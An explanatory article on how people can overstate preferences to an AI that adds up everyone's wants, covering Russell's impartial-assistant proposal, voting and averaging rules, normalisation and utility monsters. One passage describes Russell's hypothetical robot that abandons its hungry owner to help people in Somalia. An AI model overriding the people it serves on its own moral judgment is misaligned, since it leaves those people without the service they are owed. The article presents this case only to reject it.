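# Strategic exaggeration of preferences to impartial AI assistants

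## An assistant that weighs everyone's wants

Strategic exaggeration of preferences means overstating how much one cares about an outcome to sway a decision that depends on how much people care. Economists and political scientists have long studied it in voting, auctions and public spending. It matters for artificial intelligence because of a proposal that an AI system should consider everyone its choices affect, estimate how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, and choose whatever satisfies those preferences most in total, without favouring anyone. Such a system is an *impartial aggregator*. It can learn how much people want things only from what they say and do, which they have a good deal of control over.

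### Russell's proposal

The best-known version appears in *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell offers AI designers three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell repeated these principles almost word for word in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

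Russell uses "preferences" to mean anything that could affect which of two future lives a person would choose, if they could first watch a film showing each whole life in full detail. The machine learns to predict these preferences without adopting them. For example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns what vegetarians want to eat, but it can still cook meat for the neighbours when they borrow it for a dinner party. Russell thinks a machine could in principle keep a separate model of the preferences of each of the eight billion people on Earth.

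None of that tells the machine what to do when people want different things. Russell's answer, which he calls plausible rather than settled, is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, or "to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities". (A utility is a number for how desirable someone finds an outcome.) He leans on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's choices under risk are consistent in the way standard decision theory requires, that the choices of an agent acting for all of them are consistent in the same way, and that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone else is. Then the agent must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

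W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal, so equal weighting is a moral premise added to the theorem. With equal weights and a fixed group of people, maximising the sum and maximising the average lead to the same choices, because dividing every total by the same number does not change their order.

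Russell points out that the proof assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. If they don't, the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose expectations turn out right. His example is a pair of children, one sure of rain and keen on the cinema, the other sure of sun and keen on the beach. Both happily accept "cinema if it rains, beach if it's sunny", because each expects to get their own choice. Russell also notes that Harsanyi wanted to ignore the preferences of people who wish others harm, so even his sum leaves out some of what people want.

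Russell has since defended a simple utilitarian AI, which adds up utilities for all of humanity, against the worry that it would flatten cultural differences. In a reply that the editor of Noema magazine printed (Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*), he argues that when the AI's action affects only Chinese people, its choice will reflect their values, and likewise for Americans. When an action affects both, he says, somebody has to make trade-offs, as they would if the United Nations were deciding.

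The alternative is an *owner-loyal assistant*, which pursues only the preferences of one person or organisation. In *Human Compatible*, the loyal version of the robot Robbie attends only to its owner, Harriet. Russell objects that such a robot would serve a callous owner at everyone else's expense. The economist Robin Hanson replies in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, that other people's robots would keep it in check.

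But Russell doesn't end up with a purely impartial machine either. He imagines Harriet coming home hungry and asking for dinner, only for Robbie to announce that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving. Nobody would buy that robot, so nobody would build it. Russell calls this the Somalia problem and concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. That makes Robbie a *partly loyal assistant*, one that counts everybody's preferences but gives its owner's extra weight. Russell starts from the equal-weight sum but finds that a machine that followed it wouldn't sell, so it is not quite fair to cite him as the advocate of strict impartiality, as people sometimes do.

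### One system, several people

Plenty of software already serves more than one person, though none adds up the wants of all humanity. A chatbot in a group chat of flatmates takes requests from all of them and often has to give them a single answer. A recommender system uses the clicks and ratings of millions of people to decide what each of them sees next. Workplace assistants take instructions from several levels at once. According to Anthropic's *Organization instructions in Claude for Government*, administrators can write instructions that apply to every user and every conversation in the organisation, while each user can add instructions for their own conversations. This system layers instructions and doesn't add users' preferences together.

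The closest thing to real summing happens earlier, in training. Developers commonly shape a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual method assumes that everyone's judgements reflect one true reward function, with some noise. If the judges want different things, fitting one function to all of them amounts to combining their preferences, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues call "rather intransparent or flawed".

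Russell co-wrote that paper, which addresses who gets asked, a question his book mostly leaves aside. Conitzer and colleagues start from the *stakeholders*, meaning everyone the system will affect, and note that developers usually cannot consult them all. Developers have instead recruited evaluators through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk. A model that very many people use therefore reflects the pooled judgements of a much smaller group, and each evaluator's opinion affects many users.

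### Whom assistants serve in 2026

Developers' documents show that today's assistants are not impartial aggregators. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, though Anthropic says the hierarchy is not strict. The web edition, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose *interests* Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

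In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are meant to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec, which sets out how they should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that if its models obeyed or refused according to its view of the social good, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

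OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October, reorganising it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is at most a small step towards impartiality, since the chain of command remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

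Of the three types, the partly loyal assistant fits these documents best. It gives outsiders some weight and principals more, though neither company puts a number on the difference. The "owner" is also several parties, ranked from the developer at the top to the user at the bottom. The documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies say the models do not always behave that way.

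### A shared room on Saturday

In a simple example of the impartial proposal, an AI assistant decides how the residents of an apartment building use their one shared room. On Saturday the room can host a band rehearsal (R), a film (F) or quiet study (Q), but only one of them. Three residents care about the result, and their true utilities are as follows.

| | Rehearsal (R) | Film (F) | Quiet study (Q) |
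|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **11** | **9** |

An impartial aggregator given these numbers would show the film. Only Ben gets his favourite. Ana gives up 3 points compared with a rehearsal and Chloe gives up 2 compared with quiet study, but the group would lose more under any other choice. An assistant loyal only to Ana would pick the rehearsal, and one loyal only to Chloe would pick quiet study.

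*Welfare* is the sum of people's true utilities, so the film yields a welfare of 11. *Intensity* is how strongly someone prefers one option to another, as distinct from how they rank them. Ben and Chloe both rank rehearsal last, but Ben would lose 5 points if it replaced the film and Chloe would lose only 3.

Rankings alone omit how strongly people want each option, which can matter. Each of the three residents has a different favourite, so a count of first choices ends in a tie. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. One standard rule scores each option by its position on every ballot. Another eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts. The third compares options head to head and, if the majorities form a cycle, drops the narrowest one. Knowing intensities won't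 settle every such dispute, but it does give an aggregator a reason to prefer one answer.

The assistant has to work from *reports* rather than the table. A report is anything it takes as evidence of a person's preferences, whether a statement ("I'd really hate to lose the rehearsal"), a rating out of ten, or behaviour such as turning up to every film night. Russell saw that treating behaviour as a report complicates his third principle. In *Human Compatible* he remarks that things "get more interesting" once people make choices to influence the robot.

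A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into a decision and sometimes also into payments. "Add up the reported numbers and choose the highest total" and "do whatever Ana says" are both mechanisms. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. This standard is demanding because a mechanism fails it if even one person would gain from a false report in a single situation. "Do whatever Ana says" is a poor way to run a shared room, but it is strategyproof. Ana gets what she asks for, so she has no reason to misreport, and Ben's and Chloe's reports have no effect.

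### What "twice as much" means

The table rests on the assumption that one point stands for the same strength of desire in every row, which ordinary utility theory does not guarantee.

Ben, for example, has R at 0, Q at 4 and F at 5. One way to find such numbers is to offer him a choice between quiet study for certain and a gamble that gives him the film with probability p and the rehearsal otherwise. If he is indifferent between them when p is 0.8, then quiet study sits four-fifths of the way up from rehearsal to film, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. His choices determine that four-fifths but not the numbers themselves, since scores of 0, 40 and 50, or of 100, 104 and 105, would predict exactly the same choices. In general, anyone can replace a utility u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, without changing the choices it predicts. The scale has no natural zero, because b is free,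 and no natural unit, because a is free. The zero and unit of the Celsius scale are arbitrary in the same way, which is why 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

So Ben can meaningfully say that his preference for film over rehearsal is 1.25 times as strong as his preference for quiet study over rehearsal, because he measures both in his own unit, which cancels out. When Ana tells Ben "I want it twice as much as you", she is comparing amounts in two different units, so her claim needs a further assumption about how his points convert into hers.

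Some economists have thought that no such assumption could be justified. *Human Compatible* quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that every mind is inscrutable to every other, and Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, who held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Russell illustrates the problem with Alice, who may value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1000 and −1000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so an observer cannot tell from that trade which scale is hers. Russell nonetheless suspects that comparisons between people do mean something, that people's scales differ but "typically not by very large factors", and that machines could gradually learn the differences.

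The missing zero does not affect the choice in the shared room. Adding 100 to each of Ben's numbers adds 100 to every total, so the film still wins. The missing unit can change the result. Suppose that one of Ana's points is worth k of Ben's or Chloe's. The totals become 6k for the rehearsal, 3k + 8 for the film and 9 for quiet study. The film wins when k lies between 1/3 and 8/3, quiet study wins below that range, and the rehearsal wins above it. Any of the three options can therefore come out best, with no change in how anyone ranks them or in what gambles anyone would accept. If Ana feels things three times as keenly as her neighbours, the rehearsal is the right choice. That difference is far smaller than the one imagined for utility monsters, hypothetical beings whose gains are so enormous that they outweigh everyone else's interests in a sum.

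The same arithmetic describes an assistant that is partly loyal to its owner. If it multiplies Ana's numbers by three, the totals are the same whether it does so because she feels more or because she owns it, and Saturday is noisy in both cases.

The example assumes that k is 1, which fixes the unit, and that showing the film really is best for the three residents together. The assistant cannot assume either and has to get both the numbers and the unit from what Ana, Ben and Chloe report.

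## Why overstating pays when reports are added or averaged

Suppose the assistant asks each resident to score the three options, adds up the scores and picks the highest total. If Ana and Ben give their true utilities, Chloe does better by lying and scoring quiet study 10 instead of 5. Its total rises from 9 to 14 while the film stays at 11, so she gets an evening worth 5 to her instead of one worth 3. Chloe gains 2, but Ana loses 3 and Ben loses 1, so welfare falls from 11 to 9.

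Chloe could also have made quiet study win by lowering the film's score instead of inflating quiet study's. If she had left quiet study at 5 and scored the film 0 instead of 3, the film's total would have dropped to 8 and quiet study would have won with 9. Understating a rival works as well as overstating a favourite, because only the gap between the totals matters. Chloe gives up nothing by lying in either way, since a big number is as easy to report as a small one.

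### Escalation

The others can do the same. If scores have no upper limit, Ana can score the rehearsal 15, which beats quiet study's 14. Ben can then raise the film to 10, for a total of 16, and Chloe can raise quiet study to 13 and win again with 17. Each wants a different option, so at least two of them are always disappointed, and either of those two can win by reporting a large enough score. The game therefore has no *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of reports in which nobody could gain by changing only their own.

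A limit of 10 stops people from raising their reports indefinitely. Suppose all three give 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else. Every option then totals 10, and if the assistant breaks the tie at random, expected welfare is (6 + 11 + 9)/3, or about 8.67. That is worse than the film, and slightly worse than the quiet study, which was chosen when only Chloe lied.

But the tie isn't stable either. Chloe can expect only 2.67 from the draw, the average of 0, 3 and 5. If she gives the film 10 as well, it wins with 20 and she gets 3 for certain. Ana can't overturn that, Ben has his favourite, and Chloe can't do better. Ben might move first by giving quiet study 10, since it is worth 4 to him and the draw is worth 3. Ana would then face an evening worth nothing to her and would back the film herself. As long as everyone gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to their least favourite, the film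 wins in every equilibrium. The residents end up with the option that honest reports would have chosen, even though their reports are very different from their true utilities. This happens because the film is a bearable second choice for both Ana and Chloe, and a different group of neighbours might not have such an option.

Scores tend towards the ends of the scale because, in a large group, one person's score changes an option's chance of winning roughly in proportion to its size. If one extra point is worth adding, so is every other point the scale allows. *Preference intensity representation* (2014) proves that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, apart from a change of scale. A scale from 0 to 10 therefore works just like a yes-or-no vote on each option, and strategic voters have no reason to use the grades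 in between.

### Losing the information about intensity

With only two options, claiming the maximum can never hurt the person who does it, because there is no second choice to fall back on. Suppose 51 people prefer A to B by 1 point, 49 prefer B to A by 9, and everyone scores their less preferred option 0. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by 441 to 51. If everyone scores their preferred option 10, A wins by 510 to 490 and welfare drops from 441 to 51, but nobody has a reason to lower their score.

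The assistant asked for scores to learn how much people cared, but it has ended up running a majority vote. A nearly indifferent majority can then outvote a minority that cares intensely, which adding up scores was supposed to prevent. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* opens its argument with this problem, the usual complaint against majority voting.

A cleverer rule can do little to help if no money changes hands. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) considers a homeowners' association deciding whether to renovate its pool. A member who mildly wants the renovation and one who desperately wants it both want the highest possible chance of it going ahead. If a stronger claim raised that chance, the mild member would make one too. So honesty can be everyone's best policy only if the strength a member reports makes no difference, on average, to the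 probability of the renovation.

Azrieli and colleagues show that with three or more members whose stakes differ, a rule that treats everyone alike can sometimes still make use of intensity. In their example, two members nearly always stand to gain 10 or lose 100, and a third nearly always stands to gain or lose 1. The best rule that counts only yeses and noes requires unanimity and yields expected welfare of about 2.6. A rule that also approves a proposal on scores of 10, 10 and −1 yields about 5, and honest reporting is still each member's best policy on average if the others are honest. The scores show which members have a lot at stake, and nobody can raise their own average influence by exaggerating. However, everyone must know in advance how likely each member is to hold each value, and the approach fails if the rule has to be strategyproof. Kim found a rule for three options that uses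 intensities, keeps people honest in the same average sense and beats every rule based on rankings alone. So intensity is not always lost, though it is lost when people simply add up scores and everyone exaggerates.

### When every report moves the result

In the shared room, a false score matters only if it changes the winner. Other outcomes change with every report, so the temptation to exaggerate is more constant. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a provider that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialisms in the same city. Each group reports how much it values each possible output. The provider then trains the model to maximise the sum of the groups' expected values, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

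Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can always gain by misreporting, whatever the other groups report, if it values some outputs more than others and places at least a little value on even its least favourite. The group understates the value of its least favourite output, which shifts the trained model towards the outputs it likes. This holds even though the provider makes every group's values share the same maximum or the same total. The resulting model is worse for the groups taken together.

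Averages also respond to every report. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's response from 0 to 10, each of whom wants the average to land on the rating they think it deserves. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6. Honest ratings average 5. If the low rater gives it a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to 3. (A median would stay at 6.)

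They leave the story there, but the other two raters can respond. To bring an average of n reports to an ideal b, a person should report

n × b − (the sum of everyone else's reports),

or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. For the low rater facing two 6s, this gives 9 − 12 = −3, hence the 0. If one of the others now recalculates, the formula gives 18 − 6 = 12, so that rater reports 10 and the average climbs to 5.33. The remaining rater needs 18 − 10 = 8, which brings the average to exactly 6. Ratings of 0, 9 and 9 would do equally well. In either case the two high raters have what they want and the low rater has nowhere lower to go. The result is 3 points from the low rater's ideal, when honesty all round would have left it only 2 points away. The low rater had 3 points of room below an honest rating, while the other two had 4 points each above theirs.

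Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out where such contests end. They assume that each person has an ideal outcome and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Every equilibrium then produces the same outcome. People whose ideal lies above it report the top of the scale, people whose ideal lies below it report the bottom, and only someone whose ideal is exactly the outcome may report anything in between. For n people with equal influence and a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome is

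y = median(b₁, …, bₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n),

where the b's are the ideals. On the raters' ten-point scale, the numbers to sort are 3, 6, 6, 3.33 and 6.67, and the middle one is 6.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to outcomes with several dimensions. In equilibrium, if everyone has a different ideal, at most one person's report lies inside the boundary of the permitted range, and that person gets exactly the outcome they wanted. People approach an equilibrium even without knowing one another's ideals, if they take turns revising their reports and each looks only at what the others currently report.

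The harm this does to the result varies a lot. Four people with ideals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would report 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the average would be 5, just as it would if they were honest. But suppose 71 people out of 100 want 7.1 and 29 want 0. Honest reports average about 5. In equilibrium the 71 report 10, the 29 still report 0, and the average is 7.1. That is close to the biggest gap possible in a large group, since Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, show that the strategic average differs from the honest one by at most about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also point out that people who want something near the middle, rather than extremists, have the most strategic power, because someone who truly wants 0 has no way to overstate it.

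The French training tax is a real example. Firms can choose which schools and colleges receive the tax they pay, so the overall split is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each pays. According to Renault and Trannoy, firms, especially small ones, typically fund a single institution. The theory predicts this, though a small firm might also pick one college because it is easier.

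### What weakens the incentive

Each person has less to gain from exaggerating in a larger group. A rater who lowers their rating from 3 to 0 lowers the average by 3/n, which is 1 point among three raters and 0.03 points among a hundred. *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* proves more generally that, under rules that treat everyone alike, the most anyone can gain by misreporting becomes small in large groups if and only if a single person's influence shrinks towards zero.

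People with less influence also have to exaggerate more. Someone with a tenth of the total weight who wants to move the average by one point has to move their own report by ten. Li and colleagues find that people exaggerate by a factor of one over their weight until they reach the end of the scale. In one of their examples, ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone has equal influence. With ten people, nine in ten reports end up at 0 or 1, and with a hundred people, 99 in a hundred do. The combined effect doesn't shrink as the group grows. The 71 people in the earlier example could be 71 million, and together they would still shift the result by two points, even though each would gain almost nothing from their own exaggeration.

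This means that even a slight dislike of lying can keep a rater honest. In a group of a hundred, a rater who would give up 0.03 of a point to stay honest has no reason to exaggerate. A few such people can sometimes prevent exaggeration from changing the result. In the vote between A and B, suppose all 49 supporters of B claim the full 10. A then needs at least 49 of its 51 supporters to do the same, so three honest ones are enough to let B win. So few are enough only because the two sides are nearly equal in number. If 60 people preferred A by 1 point and 40 preferred B by 9, A could win with only 38 exaggerators. Experiments would be needed to find out how strongly people dislike this kind of lying.

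People who don't know what others will report may also exaggerate less, because exaggerating can backfire. Suppose Chloe expects the others to score honestly but isn't sure what Ben prefers. He may have the preferences in the table, or he may have a friend in the band and score the rehearsal 6, the film 5 and quiet study 0. Chloe gives quiet study 10 and must decide how to score the film.

| Chloe's score for the film | Ben as in the table | Ben with a friend in the band |
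|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quiet study wins | Rehearsal wins |
| 5 | Quiet study wins | Film wins |
| 10 | Film wins | Film wins |

A score of 5 gives her the best result she can get in both cases, so a middle score is useful here. She is still exaggerating, since her true values are 5 for quiet study and 3 for the film. The large-election theorem doesn't cover cases like this. *Overstating*, a working paper on the same problem, likewise finds that voters in small electorates need not overstate, and that offering them finer grades does little to change which candidates can win.

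Ignorance about the others is weak protection against overstating. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security, since a designer often can't guarantee that people will stay ignorant. It doesn't help at all in the choice between A and B, because the maximum claim is best whatever the others do. Under averaging, Li and colleagues find that people still push their reports towards the ends of the scale when they know only how others' ideals are distributed, and Renault and Trannoy report that in large groups the result converges to the same point either way.

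### Who loses when only some exaggerate

An honest person is hurt when opponents exaggerate and may be helped when allies do. If A's 51 supporters all claim 10 while B's supporters honestly report 9, A wins by 510 to 441, and each of B's 49 supporters loses 9 points. If only B's supporters exaggerate, the outcome stays the same, because B was already winning. In the example with three raters, if the low rater gives a 0 and one high rater responds with a 10, the average recovers from 4 to 5.33 while the other high rater stays at an honest 6.

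People with the strongest true preferences are at a disadvantage even if they are willing to lie. Someone whose honest score is already the maximum of 10 can't go higher, so the assistant can't tell them apart from a neighbour who reports 10 instead of an honest 2. Raising the maximum to 100 wouldn't solve this, because the neighbour could report 100 too.

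## Utility monsters and attempts to fix the scale

Chloe won the room by changing one score. Ana can win it more crudely by multiplying all three of her scores by ten. She reports 60 for the rehearsal, 30 for the film and 0 for quiet study. The totals are 60, 38 and 9, so the rehearsal wins. Compared with the film, Ana gains 3 points of true utility, but Ben loses 5 and Chloe loses 3, so welfare falls from 11 to 6.

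Ana's report is hard to disprove. Multiplying all her scores by ten doesn't change the choices they predict, so the assistant could watch her decisions for years without detecting any exaggeration. She might also really feel everything ten times as strongly as her neighbours do, in which case the rehearsal is the best use of the room.

### Nozick's monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick took that possibility to its extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters that gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Maximising total utility would require sacrificing everyone else "in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this unacceptable and offered it as an objection to utilitarianism.

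Nozick's monster is sincere and its gains are real. But someone who reports a huge number to an assistant may be pretending, as Ana is, or may have learned to care that much because it gets results. A sum-maximiser that accepts the number makes the right choice, by its own standard, if the sender is a real monster, and the wrong one if the sender is pretending. If the sender has cultivated the feeling, the choice is right in the present case but gives everybody a reason to cultivate stronger feelings.

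If utility monsters were impossible, the assistant could safely dismiss any enormous claim. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell suspects that most people can't imagine a being so happy that feeding everyone to it would maximise utility. He compares fifty guaranteed extra years of good life with a coin flip between a hundred extra years and instant death. Taking the gamble seems irrational, which suggests that a hundred good years aren't worth twice as much as fifty. One being's happiness may therefore have a limit, in which case the creature Nozick's readers picture would gain only a little from eating people.

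Suffering seems to have no such limit, so Chappell imagines an unkillable monster in agony and a pile of resources that belongs to nobody. A share that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. He thinks it is very plausibly right to give the monster everything, even though its interests then outweigh everyone else's combined. He attributes the force of Nozick's example either to a failure of imagination or to prioritarianism, the idea that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. If he is right, someone pretending to be a utility monster would do better to feign agony than delight.

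Conscious software might be a real utility monster, able to get far more happiness from resources than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, prefer the term "super-beneficiary". On fast hardware, a digital mind could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that cut human pleasures short. Digital minds might also need so little energy that what one person needs for a month would run ten of them for a year. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend giving digital minds everything. If digital minds got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, total welfare would be almost as high as possible, and the world would be so rich that humans might still find it 90% as good as having everything.

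*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument conflates one individual outweighing humanity with a great many individuals doing so collectively. This distinction matters because rescaling can limit one enormous claim but not a billion modest ones. Either way, an assistant that may one day serve such minds can't treat an enormous claim as proof of lying.

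### Learning to want more, or less

Philosophers have mostly discussed cultivated wants as *expensive tastes*. John Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice means giving everyone equal welfare, the second person should get more money. Ronald Dworkin pressed this objection to equal welfare in 1981, adding that the extra money seems especially unfair when someone has deliberately cultivated the taste. He concluded that justice should equalise resources instead.

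Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, thought Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place, and that people should be compensated for bad luck but not for their choices. He contrasts a shopper who buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market, with a patient who needs dialysis. Both may need twice the usual resources to be as well off as other people, but only the shopper could easily have avoided needing more.

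These arguments concern equal welfare. A sum-maximiser instead puts resources where they do the most good, so a person who needs champagne to get the pleasure others get from beer will tend to receive less. Under a sum, people benefit from having *strong* feelings, particularly distress at missing out. Suppose Chloe dwells on her Saturday study sessions until she truly can't enjoy a film instead. Her utility for the film falls from 3 to 0, the film's total falls to 8, and quiet study wins with 9. She hasn't lied, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. But the residents now get 9 points of welfare from the room instead of a possible 11, and Chloe gets none on any Saturday when the film still wins.

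An assistant could try to follow Cohen and discount feelings that people chose to have, but it would then need to know how each feeling arose. Cohen admits that this is often unclear. He says that with many grumpy people, it is very hard to tell whether they are to blame for being grumpy.

People also learn to want less. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by Jon Elster, uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour as a model of how people fit their wants to what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen made the related point that people long deprived by poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction makes their situation look better than it is. Adding up people's reports then gives too little weight to the deprived, even if nobody lies. If Ben has been refused the room so often that he has stopped caring and scores every option 0, the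 film and the rehearsal tie at 6, and the assistant would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

The obvious way to counter Ana's trick is to rescale each person's scores before adding them, which is called *normalisation*. The simplest version subtracts a person's lowest score from all their scores, then divides the results by the gap between their highest and lowest scores, so everyone's scores run from 0 to 1.

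| | Rehearsal (R) | Film (F) | Quiet study (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **2.1** | **1.8** |

Multiplying all of Ana's scores by ten or a million now changes nothing, because the division cancels it. The film wins, as it should. But Chloe can still get the room for quiet study by scoring the film anything below 0.3. A score of 0, for example, cuts the film's total to 1.5, against 1.8 for quiet study. Rescaling cancels lies about the size of the whole scale but not lies about where the middle options sit on it, which is also why the groups that Sun and colleagues studied could still gain by misreporting normalised values.

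*Variance normalisation* is meant to counter the second kind of lie. It divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores have the same spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. Pushing scores to the extremes increases their spread, so the rule shrinks them again. With honest reports, the film gets 5.00, quiet study 4.28 and the rehearsal 2.45.

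The case for it rests on some short mathematics. Measure a person's true utilities u and reported scores v from their own averages. Suppose that an extra reported point raises any option's chance of winning by the same small amount, taken equally from the other options. What the person can expect to gain from a report is then proportional to

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ.

If the rule fixes the spread of v, this sum is largest when v is proportional to u, which is an honest report. So people who have no idea which options are front runners should report honestly under variance normalisation, whereas the 0–1 rule still gives them a reason to push their scores to the ends of the scale.

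Chloe, however, knows the rehearsal can't win, so only the gap between the film and quiet study matters to her. If she scores the film 0, her normalised score for quiet study drops from 2.43 to 2.12, but her score for the film drops further, from 1.46 to 0, and quiet study wins by 3.97 to 3.54. Real voters usually know something about who is ahead, and often disagree about it, so it isn't obvious that variance normalisation beats the simpler rule in practice.

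Another weakness of both rules is that the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth use for the room, a peanut-tasting evening, which nobody wants. Ana has a severe allergy and values it at −24, while Ben and Chloe value it at 0. Under the 0–1 rule, Ana's scale has to stretch down to −24, so her preference for the film over quiet study shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and quiet study now beats the film by 2.6 to 2.5. Under variance normalisation, quiet study wins by 4.11 to 3.86. Without rescaling, the film would still win with 11.

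Chloe could therefore win votes by proposing options that Ana hates, even if everyone scores honestly. Variance normalisation can weaken this tactic by giving unlikely options less weight in calculating the spread, though people may then argue about which options are likely. An administrator could also fix the reference options before anyone knows which decisions are coming.

### People who really do care more

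The main objection to normalisation is that it discards real differences along with fake ones. In the earlier vote, 51 people preferred A by 1 point and 49 preferred B by 9. Rescaling makes everyone's gap equal to 1, so A wins by 51 to 49. This is the same bad outcome that universal exaggeration produced, even though everyone has been honest here.

Shulman and Bostrom raise three further objections to rules that give all agents an equal say. A digital thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, might get as much weight as a person. The rules leave out emotion, which people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is. And powerful parties, who could do well on their own, may not agree to a rule that gives them no more weight than the weak.

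Part of the reply is that the lost information was never very secure. If everybody would have exaggerated, the 49 were going to lose anyway, and normalisation at least stops the honest among them from losing to liars. That makes the cost of the rule depend on how many people would really have lied. Normalisation also helps people who claim too little. If Ben has become so discouraged that he scores the options 0, 0.5 and 0.4, rescaling stretches them back to 0, 1 and 0.8. (It can't help him if he scores everything 0, or if, like the fox, he has changed his mind about which option is best.)

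A better reply is to rescale across many decisions at once. Suppose the same hundred people also choose between C and D. The 51 prefer C by 9 points and the 49 prefer D by 1. Across both decisions, everyone has 10 points at stake. After each person's points are divided by 10, B wins the first vote by 44.1 to 5.1 and C wins the second by 45.9 to 4.9, so each side gets its way on the decision it cares about most. The rule still fails anyone who cares more about every decision. If the 49 have 9 points at stake in each vote and the 51 have only 1 in each, the majority wins both.

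The remaining disagreement is arguably between people who want the rule to measure feeling and others who want it to be fair regardless of what people feel.

Equal say also gives anyone who can copy themselves a new way to cheat. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would have to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share a single vote with the copies.

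### Multiplying instead of adding

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that needs no common scale. It starts from each person's *fallback*, which is what they get without an agreement, and picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. Suppose that without an agreement the room stays locked, which all three residents value at 0. The film scores 3 × 5 × 3 = 45, the rehearsal 6 × 0 × 0 = 0, and quiet study 0 × 4 × 5 = 0. If Ana multiplies her numbers by ten, the film scores 450 and the others still score 0.

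Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The rule never picks an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It treats people in identical positions identically. Changing the unit or zero of someone's utilities doesn't change its choice. Neither does removing options it didn't pick, as long as the fallbacks stay the same.

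A rule that ignores scale also ignores real intensity. If each person's fallback in the choice between A and B is the option they like less, choosing either one for certain leaves somebody with no gain, so the product of everyone's gains is zero. If the assistant can use a lottery, the product is largest when A has a 51% chance and B has 49%. The 9 points at stake for each of B's supporters do not affect those odds.

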